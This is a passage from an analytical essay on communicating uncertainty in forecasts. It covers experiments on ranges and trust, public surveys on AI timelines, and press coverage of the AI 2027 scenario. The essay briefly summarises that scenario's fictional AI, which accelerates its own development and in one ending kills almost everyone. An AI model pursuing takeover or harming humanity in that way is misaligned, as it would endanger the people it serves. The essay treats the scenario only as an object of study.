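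Kerr and colleagues used real figures because they did not want to mislead people during a pandemic, so the projection's range was wider than the range for the current figure. This makes the two harder to compare, but the wider range should have lowered trust in the projection, and it did not. However, the projection looked only a week ahead.

### A century of sea-level rise

Lauren Howe, a social psychologist, and her colleagues used a forecast with a horizon closer to those in AI. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* describes their experiment, published in 2019, on a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. One group read that global warming would raise the oceans by about 4 feet over the next 100 years. A second group also read a worst case, and a third also read both a best case of 1 foot and a worst case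 of 7 feet. The share of people reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the third group than in the first.

Half of the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects of sea-level rise worse "in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit and left high trust 4.9 points less common than among people who had read only the single estimate, a swing of nearly 13 points. The results held across education levels and party affiliations.

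Howe's explanation is that people do not expect exact predictions. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, her account of the work, she notes that people who hear a forecast high of 67 °F already expect the temperature to be close to that, not exactly that. If that is right, a speaker who gives best and worst cases confirms the audience's belief that forecasts are inexact.

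The storm-surge result is harder to interpret. Besides admitting ignorance, the extra text told readers that warming would make hurricanes more intense and push sea water farther inland. Some readers may have lost trust because the message had become more alarming, or just longer and more complicated. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from the one Howe's team favours, which is that admitting an uncertainty without giving its limits cancels the benefit of stating limits elsewhere.

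### Choosing whether to follow advice

Forecasters want people to act on their forecasts, but ratings on a seven-point trust scale measure only opinion. Gaertig and Simmons tested whether people would use a forecast by paying participants for accurate predictions. In one study, people guessed how 100 others had answered questions such as whether they preferred politics to sports. They chose an adviser's best guess over their own 34.8% of the time when it came alone, 40.6% when it came with a 75% interval and 40.8% when it came with a wider 95% interval. They also rated the same guess as more accurate when it came with an interval.

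In another study, in July 2020, participants predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. They then saw a forecast from one of 16 real epidemiological models and could revise their answer. They moved 48% of the way to the model's best guess when it was shown without an interval, and 52% when it was shown with one.

The gain came mostly from people whose own first guess lay outside the interval, perhaps because the interval showed them how far off they were. In the COVID-19 study, people whose guess was already inside the interval moved less when they saw it, 37% of the way instead of 43%. Most of the sports studies did not show that reversal, but it is a reason for caution about very wide intervals. Almost any date that a listener has in mind for human-level AI would fall between 2027 and 2050, so most listeners who heard that interval would conclude that the expert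 agreed with them.

An earlier paper, Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), separates how an adviser speaks from what she advises. In its 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event with an adviser's help. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, giving a numerical probability or calling one event "more likely" than another. In two studies that made them choose between advisers, they were more likely to choose the uncertain advice than the certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

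Gaertig and Simmons's result partly answers Radzevick and Moore's finding that customers prefer confident advisers. All the advisers in that earlier finding's experiment admitted some uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with advice that allowed for no uncertainty, which a sensible person may distrust when the subject is a future event. A forecaster who gives a wide range may therefore earn more trust than one who names a year as if it were certain.

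### What the reviews add

The individual experiments seem to be representative. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 had found no effect in either direction. The overall result was the same for the seven studies with the cleanest designs, where the comparison group saw no hint of uncertainty and nothing else differed between the groups. Most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator, so they cannot show how expressing uncertainty affects trust in a named expert with a reputation, critics and rivals.

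*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and divided them by type of uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised the credibility of the message or speaker (d = 0.09). Technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, had no effect on credibility but made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.15). These averages are small, but effects may be larger in particular settings.

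In some studies, though, giving a range did reduce trust. Kreps and Kriner found that people who saw a projection of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States that gave people information about whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Adding the margin of error to a plain-language summary reduced Norwegians' trust in the information, but the drop among Americans was much smaller and not significant. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a study in which messengers discussing the side effects of an acne medicine seemed less credible if they gave a range instead of a single figure. When the range was fairly narrow, a local doctor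 kept her credibility but a drug company did not.

Prior beliefs may also affect trust. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected that people who already agreed with the evidence would trust it less when a communicator added uncertainty. If so, an audience convinced that AI will arrive soon would trust a wide forecast less than a narrow one, even if its median were early. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for migration, although they compared people with different general attitudes to immigration, not people who did and did not expect that particular figure.

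### Do readers take the range in?

Researchers have offered several explanations for why numeric ranges harm trust less than verbal hedges do. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise, so a speaker who gives one can admit uncertainty and still sound competent. Kerr and colleagues point to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known risk to an unknown one. A reader told that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" has to guess by how much, and may imagine a large difference.

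Many readers may barely register the range. In the first experiment, the verbal sentence made the number seem much more uncertain than the range did, though van der Bles and colleagues had intended the two to be equivalent. Doubling the range did not make the number seem more uncertain. In Kerr's study of daily deaths, people who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 rated the projection no more uncertain than people who saw no range. When van der Bles and colleagues analysed the migration experiment further, they found that statements of uncertainty reduced trust only by making the number seem less certain. If so, a range that readers don't notice will not reduce their trust, but it will not inform them either.

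Readers' failure to notice the uncertainty can't fully explain why ranges did little harm to trust. In the migration experiment, people who saw the range thought the figure clearly less certain (d = 0.50) but did not trust it significantly less. BBC readers also noticed the uncertainty, if only slightly. Howe's participants must have noticed something, or their trust would not have risen. Still, the evidence that ranges are harmless is strongest where readers had little idea whether the range was wide. Few people know, for example, whether a margin of 71,000 is large for a count of the unemployed. A listener is more likely to notice the width of an AI forecast, and to react to it, because a span of 23 years is easy to grasp.

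### From these ranges to AI dates

An honest range for AI timelines is also much wider than any range in these experiments. One rough way to compare them is to divide the top of each range by the bottom, measuring AI timelines in years from the date of the forecast to the event.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unemployed in the UK | 1,484,000 | 1,413,000–1,555,000 | 1.1 |
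| COVID-19 deaths per day in the coming week | 591 | 371–1,081 | 2.9 |
| People aged 70–80 needing hospital care | 17% | 10–34% | 3.4 |
| Sea-level rise over 100 years | 4 feet | 1–7 feet | 7 |
| Fall in UK unemployment | 116,000 | 17,000–215,000 | 13 |
| Years until transformative AI, according to Ord | 12 | 3–100 | 33 |

The ratio exaggerates the width of the unemployment range, because any range that starts near zero gets a high ratio. Still, two of the widest ranges did not reduce trust when given with a best estimate, and the one for sea level seems to have increased it. Width alone does not appear to destroy trust, at least when the top of the range is no more than about ten times the bottom.

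Another difference is that every value in the experimental ranges supports the same headline: unemployment fell, the sea will rise, and many old people who catch the virus need hospital care. But the two ends of Ord's interval support different plans. Someone deciding whether to start a doctorate would choose differently if transformative AI were three years away than if it were a century away. A reader can ignore the range in the unemployment story and still take away the main point, but has to deal with the range in an AI forecast to learn anything useful. Ord's imaginary policymaker is reacting to this in concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea. Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to intervals that are not so wide as to be uninformative, and many listeners would consider 3 to 100 years too wide to be informative.

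The sources differ as well. The experiments mostly attributed their figures to official reports, civil servants or scientists. AI forecasts often come from company executives, small research groups and bloggers, and the acne study suggests that audiences give commercial sources less benefit of the doubt. An academic such as Ord may lose less trust by giving a wide interval than the head of an AI company would.

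The closest match for each AI statement depends on its form:

- **A best guess with an interval.** If Kokotajlo tells a reporter "2030 is my median, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2027 and the early 2050s", the best evidence comes from the experiments that put a range beside an estimate. They predict little or no loss of trust in the number and none in him. The extrapolation is largest in width.
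- **An interval alone.** "Some time between 2027 and 2050" resembles the article that gave the fall in unemployment only as a range. Readers trusted that number about half a point less, but they thought no worse of the civil servants behind it. A forecaster who leaves out her best guess to avoid sounding too precise therefore probably loses more trust than one who includes it.
- **Words alone.** "It's very uncertain" or "nobody knows" resembles verbal uncertainty, the only form that harmed trust in the number in almost every test, and sometimes trust in the source as well. It also resembles the adviser who is "not sure". The AI Futures Project's admission that it can't name a year with confidence is of this kind when a newspaper quotes it without the numbers around it.
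- **A risk probability.** A "10% chance" of extinction is a numerical probability, which Gaertig and Simmons's participants did not mind. They did not mind "more likely" either, which gives a little comfort to people who speak of a "meaningful risk". However, the participants were predicting ordinary events, and van der Bles and colleagues warn that uncertainty may provoke stronger reactions on emotionally charged subjects, which they did not test.

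Howe's storm-surge result is relevant to any of these statements when the speaker adds that the numbers leave something out. AI forecasters often have to add this, because a war, a ban, a chip shortage or an unforeseen technical obstacle could each move the date, and a model fitted to past trends will not include all of them. Stanford News, following Howe, suggests that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. That would protect trust, but an AI forecaster who did this by dropping the unknowns would be giving a narrower forecast than the one she believes.

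A forecaster can widen the interval to account for unknown factors, as Kokotajlo did with the forecast from his group's model, instead of giving a narrow interval followed by an open-ended warning. Listeners then hear one interval with a stated probability, which is closer to Howe's best and worst cases. With an 80% interval, the forecaster can also state the 20% chance that the outcome falls outside it.

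### One unsure expert or two who disagree

In the experiments described so far, one source admitted uncertainty. The public usually hears experts disagree about AI, with one naming 2028 and another 2045. Psychologists call this kind of uncertainty conflict, to distinguish it from the ambiguity of a single vague or wide estimate.

People seem to dislike disagreement among experts more than shared uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues' 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research in which readers found a source less credible when half of the experts affirmed a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Both versions should have left readers equally unsure about the link. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a similar result for red meat and cancer, where people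 who read conflicting messages trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones. Trust fell more when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its guidance.

The evidence is more mixed than these two examples suggest. In Guo and colleagues' meta-analysis, disagreement among experts made attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.12) but did not affect credibility. One of the studies in the 2019 review found that people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers, rather than the original ones, pointed out a finding's limits. Gretton and Mastroianni describe work by Aklin and Urpelainen in which greater expert consensus raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who did not, possibly because the distrustful group suspected collusion.

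If conflict among experts does reduce trust more than ambiguity does, forecasters who narrow their answers create a problem for one another. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil drew overlapping distributions in 2023. A reporter who printed only their medians would show three experts contradicting each other, whereas the full intervals would show that all three were unsure and agreed that a wide span of years was possible. Each forecaster may gain a little attention by naming a single year, but the audience then sees a field that cannot agree, and may trust all of them less.

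A group's range, such as the 35–65% from Lifland and colleagues, raises the same difficulty. Readers may accept it more readily if they think the members share that uncertainty than if they learn that some said 35% and others 65%. Publishing each member's forecast beside the range would be more honest but, judging by the aluminium evidence, somewhat riskier for the group's reputation.

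## Whether a near date moves the public

People often defend naming a single early year by saying that it makes the public act. A listener may write to her representative if she hears "2027", but decide to worry later if she hears "some time between 2027 and 2050". In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that most changes in forecasts shouldn't alter anyone's plans, but accepts that a good estimate can serve "as a tool for outreach" and gives *AI 2027* as an example.

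This defence assumes that a near date moves people more than a distant one, and that a single date moves them more than an interval. Researchers have tested the first assumption with forecasts about AI and mostly found little effect. Nobody appears to have tested the second.

### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The most direct test is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an article in the Journal of Politics by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The three texts differed only in the year this "transformative AI" would arrive, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read nothing about timing.

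Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, a universal basic income, retraining and more money for AI research.

Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. They had drawn on construal level theory, which implies that a threat two years away should worry people more than one 36 years away, because people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. When they pooled the three groups given a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences.

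UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), first says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but later says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The article's abstract supports the later statement, since it reports no general effect of shorter timelines. The earlier one is probably a loose description of the pooled result.

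The safest reading is that reading about expert predictions of job losses made people a little more worried, whatever year they were given. Participants who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more or less alarmed than those who read about a distant one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so it doesn't follow that 2060 is the best date to give.

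The experiment could also have missed a small effect of a nearer date on policy views, but anyone who shortens a forecast to win support for regulation presumably hopes for an effect larger than a sixth of a standard deviation.

An earlier American survey found a similar indifference to dates. GovAI's *Trend across time* asked people whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, giving some no time frame and others one of 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers did not differ significantly, although anyone who expects machines to take over steadily more work should be more pessimistic about the longer periods. About a quarter of each group answered "don't know".

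*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites Menon and Zhang's result alongside a 2022 paper by Zhang, which found that the threat of automation did not change policy preferences either. It also cites Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which was built around technological unemployment and failed to win over many voters. One campaign can fail for many reasons, but Yang's at least suggests that the null results aren't peculiar to surveys.

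### What people already expected

A near date may fail to move people because they don't believe it. In a 2024 survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, few Swedes expected AI ever to do all jobs as well as humans. The researchers also asked people who expected a given development when it would come. The table groups their answers into longer periods.

| Development | Within 5 years | 6–20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
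|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22% | 56% | 4% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9% | 30% | 2% | 59% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 5% | 18% | 5% | 72% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 3% | 20% | 11% | 66% |

More than half of Swedes expected medical breakthroughs within ten years, but a forecaster who told them that AI would match humans at every job by 2029 would contradict about 95% of them.

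The "never" column probably overstates people's certainty. Fors Connolly and colleagues first asked whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to each development, so someone who thought it had a 40% chance could reasonably have chosen "will not". More people also expected superintelligence beyond human control than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans, which is odd because the superintelligence would presumably be more capable. Many of the answers may be reactions to the wording. About three quarters of the people the researchers invited did not reply.

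A listener who doubts a forecast may also come to doubt the forecaster. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will do every job within five years, and a 50% chance that the forecaster knows his subject. If he does, he will predict the event if and only if it will happen. If he doesn't, he is as likely to predict it as not. When he predicts it, she should use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, to raise her 5% to about 14% and lower the chance that he knows his subject from 50% to 9%. If he instead says "by 2060", which she thinks 28% likely, her belief in the claim should rise to 54%, and the chance that he knows his subject should fall only to 36%.

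The forecaster's numbers are invented, and real listeners don't calculate like this, but the example shows why a later deadline is easier to believe. "By 2060" covers every earlier year too, so no consistent listener can find it less likely than "by 2026". This fits UC Merced's explanation for the 2060 result, that the date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Menon and Zhang did not test the credibility of the forecasts, so that explanation remains a guess.

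Other surveys suggest nearly the opposite explanation, that Americans already expected AI soon and so learned little from a near date such as 2030. The median American in GovAI's survey gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that Americans surveyed in 2023 gave shorter timelines than the expert surveys and prediction markets of the time. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

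The public expects some AI advances later than experts do, though. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. In summer 2025 the institute had also asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. Nine months later, the superforecasters who answered both times had raised their average by 0.39 points, the experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

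Whether a near date sounds absurd or familiar seems to depend on the listener and the milestone. Someone who says "never" may ignore a forecast of 2030 because it sounds absurd, while someone who says "2028" may ignore it because it sounds familiar. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people for their own date before showing them the expert's.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Menon and Zhang's participants read about job losses, but many AI forecasters want to warn people about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested such warnings in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or its benefits.

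Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI risk raised concern about catastrophe. The headlines did not reduce concern about present harms, as people who consider talk of extinction a distraction had feared they would. Participants still worried much more about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare headlines with different dates, so their result shows that a warning can raise concern, but not that an early date raises it more.

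*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst, while those about jobs and children performed best. It offers one possible explanation, terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message. If that is right, a nearer date could strengthen this defence as well as the fear.

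Opinion shifted much more at an evening event at Harvard, though the audience was unusual. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before Soares took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey before and after.

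Survey participants chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the event, 29 people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

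Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the argument raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour on the subject.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and its views were already far from typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, against 70% in a national poll. That left little room for an increase, and the share rose to 96%. The study also had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may report what they think he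 hoped to hear, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

The event is still a useful contrast to Menon and Zhang's short texts. An hour of argument, with objections and answers, changed the views of some people who knew little about the subject. The survey asked them how likely disaster was, not when it would come, so the change can't be attributed to a precise date.

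### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied the width of an AI forecast. Menon and Zhang gave every dated group a single year, and the studies of ranges and trust were about unemployment, disease and sea level. Other recent work on AI messages tests different things. *The Information Framing Effect of “AI Unemployment”* (2024) reports seven Chinese experiments comparing two ways of expressing job losses in numbers. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, is about an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs.

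Kokotajlo's forecast, as Forethought published it in March 2026, would make good material, because researchers could give each group a different summary without telling anyone anything false. They would present it to everyone as a forecast from that month. One group would see no forecast, and the others would see one of these:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Mode | The most likely year is 2028. |
| Median | It is as likely as not to happen by 2030. |
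| Median and narrow interval | As above, with a 35% chance that it comes in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033. |
| Median and wide interval | As above, with an 80% chance that it comes between 2027 and the early 2050s. |
| Wide interval alone | There is an 80% chance that it comes between 2027 and the early 2050s. |
| Words alone | It could come soon, but the date is very uncertain. |

The most important comparison is between the median alone and the median with the wide interval, because the best guess is the same in both. The narrow interval tests whether people notice that a narrower range has a lower probability. Repeating the test with a later forecast, such as Erdil's median of 2045, would separate the effect of the interval's width from the effect of a near date.

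Researchers should ask participants for their own dates and probabilities before and after, and measure trust in the number and in the source. They should also measure something that takes effort or money, such as donating part of their survey payment to a campaign, because ticking a box in favour of regulation takes little effort. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted. Each group needs about 1,570 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. Seven groups would need about 11,000, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

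The defence of narrowing implies that people who see only "2030" will do more than people who also see the interval. If the two groups act alike, leaving out the interval gains the forecaster nothing. If neither group does more than people who saw no forecast, as Menon and Zhang's results on policy would suggest, giving a date is a poor way to move the public, with or without the interval.

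## How news reports turn distributions into dates

Reporters and headline writers decide which summary of a forecast the public sees, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides. They work from whatever the forecaster has given them. *AI 2027* is an unusually well-documented case because its authors published their distributions, spoke to the press often and later listed the mistakes they thought reporters had made.

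In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027, the company builds an AI that writes software better than any human programmer. The AI then speeds up its own development and reaches superintelligence by about the end of the year. In one ending, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, with a good deal of luck. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

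### How 2027 got into the title

The year in *AI 2027* came from Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, his median had been 2027 since late 2022 and was still 2027 when he and Lifland began the first draft in early 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2031.

By then the scenario was nearly finished. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, said in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that the authors kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because it "would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. He has also said that they didn't explicitly consider the date's power to attract attention, though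 he gave some weight to telling people that things could change very soon.

The year in the title was therefore one author's most likely year, but it was not the median estimate of any author. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, which implies about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

Telling the forecast as a story had already narrowed it, because each event in a story has to happen on a particular date and in a particular way. Lifland told Filan that many of the details were individually unlikely. He put the chance that AI would end up with the goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027, when OpenBrain has just built its superhuman programmer, as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and the superintelligence and both endings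 come after that.

### Where the authors put the uncertainty

Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* could find the uncertainty if they looked for it. In the first footnote, the authors wrote that they disagreed about timelines, that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer" than the story's, and that the story showed "something like our mode". Alexander's launch post had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A supplement on timelines opened with a graph of three distributions, one with a median of 2032.

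The main page was more ambiguous. It presented the scenario as a "best guess" and one of many possible futures, but it also gave predictive accuracy as the goal. A visitor who read only the title and the story would have seen a dated sequence of events with no range around the dates.

Lifland told Filan that the authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were. But the endings split in the third quarter of 2027, after the AI has taken over the company's research, so they convey uncertainty about whether humanity survives but not about when the crisis comes.

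On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a paragraph to the main page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

Critics also objected to a graph that the authors had publicised on social media, which showed the length of software tasks that AI could complete, with a curve rising to a superhuman programmer in March 2027. One critic found that the curve did not match the forecasting model's typical output, even in runs where a superhuman programmer arrived that month. The critic also argued that readers would take the forecast for an extrapolation of data, when much of it depended on values the authors had chosen by judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph was not representative, apologised and paid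 the critic $500 under a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors.

In the same exchange, Lifland conceded that the authors had not prominently stated how much the timelines forecast relied on judgement. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he thought it might lead general readers to dismiss as useless a forecast he considered quite informative. He said this might be motivated reasoning. Ord's imaginary policymaker illustrates the same worry, which here influenced what a forecaster wrote before any journalist was involved.

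### What the reporters heard

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose visited Kokotajlo and Lifland the week before publication. In his column, which also ran in Malaysia as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicts fully autonomous AI that is better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Roose gave no medians or intervals. He wrote that "the authors" expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years, which matched Kokotajlo's median but was too early for Lifland's.

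Kokotajlo later recalled telling Roose that his timelines were somewhat longer than the story's and explaining the difference between a median and a mode. If so, Roose left out a distinction that most of his readers would not have known. But Kokotajlo had also supplied the quotation "by the end of 2027 or so", which was a narrower and earlier answer than the median he held that week. It was also short enough for a caption, where The Star printed it as well.

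The Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast the following month. In the transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat introduces a forecast that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. Kokotajlo soon interrupts to add that the future is hard to predict, that events could go faster or slower, and that he now guesses 2028. After Douthat jokes about the extra year of human civilisation, Kokotajlo says that this important caveat about his forecast is out of the way and returns to describing what happens in early 2027. The Times put the interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

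The transcript includes the caveat because the interview ran nearly in full. A 600-word news story would have left it out, because it came in one passage and every later date in the conversation came from the scenario.

### The coverage of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which gave later dates. Several news outlets covered it as a retreat. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) appeared on 6 January, and the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post also ran stories. The group replied with a list of errors and named the outlets that had made each one.

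Its first complaint was that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied that the authors were confident of an AI milestone in 2027. The complaint best fits Inc's story, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which opened with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain has its superhuman programmer in April 2027, and the deaths come three years later, in one of the two endings. The Mirror's headline promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

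The charge is too harsh on the Guardian's text. In the version that the Irish Examiner republished as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the reporter wrote that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The headline, however, refers to a delay in the possible destruction of humanity, when the group had moved its date for AI that can program on its own. According to the article, the new forecast gives no date for humanity's destruction.

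Another complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Post and the Mirror had compared the group's old mode with the new model's output "with median parameters". This mistake is harder to see. A forecasting model has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast computing power will grow. The modeller can set every input to its median and run the model once to get a date, or run it thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and take the median date. The two methods can give quite different answers.

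Suppose a milestone takes two stages, and each stage is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run of the model at the median settings gives four years. But the median of the nine equally likely totals is seven years. Neither figure has to match the most likely total, and the forecaster's own view may differ from both because she may not fully trust the model.

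The newspapers' date for superintelligence, 2034, was also not Kokotajlo's. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and the AI Futures Project complained that four of the outlets had presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Inc reported that he "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034", apparently making the same mistake, although the group did not list that report. The date did not match Lifland's considered view either, because his median for AGI was January 2035 and superintelligence cannot arrive before AGI.

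The choice of summary determines how large the change appears to be:

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI, then the model's date for superintelligence at Lifland's settings | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

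Only the last row mixes two people, two milestones and two kinds of summary, and it gives the most dramatic story. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* did a little better. It described a delay of about three years, reported Kokotajlo's "around 2030" and noted that much uncertainty remained, but it still gave 2034 as the revised prediction. The warning in its headline came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the paper he disagreed with the scenario's timeline.

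Both the Independent and the Guardian quoted Kokotajlo's post on X, in which he wrote that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now "a bit longer still". The quotation contradicted each paper's own account of a forecaster abandoning 2027, but the reporters apparently did not recognise it as a correction.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It said that comparing its old mode with its new output was "tricky", because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results first. A reporter on a deadline in January would have found 2027 in the title of one project and 2034 on the front page of the next, and would have needed several documents and some statistics to work out that the two dates were not comparable. That excuses the Guardian more than Inc, which could have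 avoided its error about the end of the world by reading the story.

### Extinction in a headline

A risk probability is already a single number, so a headline can quote it in full. Reporters instead leave out context, such as the question asked, the spread of answers and the period the probability covers.

Grace's 2022 survey of AI researchers drew 738 replies, but she put the questions about extinction to random subsets. One subset gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another gave a median 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference is a sign of how unsettled the answers were.

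In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used the higher figure in a New York Times essay. They wrote that more than 700 researchers had taken the survey and that half of those surveyed gave a 10% or greater chance. The median is correct for that question, but only 162 people answered it.

The 2023 survey, which had nearly 3,000 respondents, led to a different headline. In January 2024 New Scientist reported that scientists saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction, which was the median for the general question. In their summary, Grace and her colleagues had instead emphasised that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance. For the question about the next hundred years, the median was 5% and the mean about 14%, because a minority gave very high answers. The headline and the summary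 are both accurate, but readers who saw only one of them would get quite different impressions depending on which they saw.

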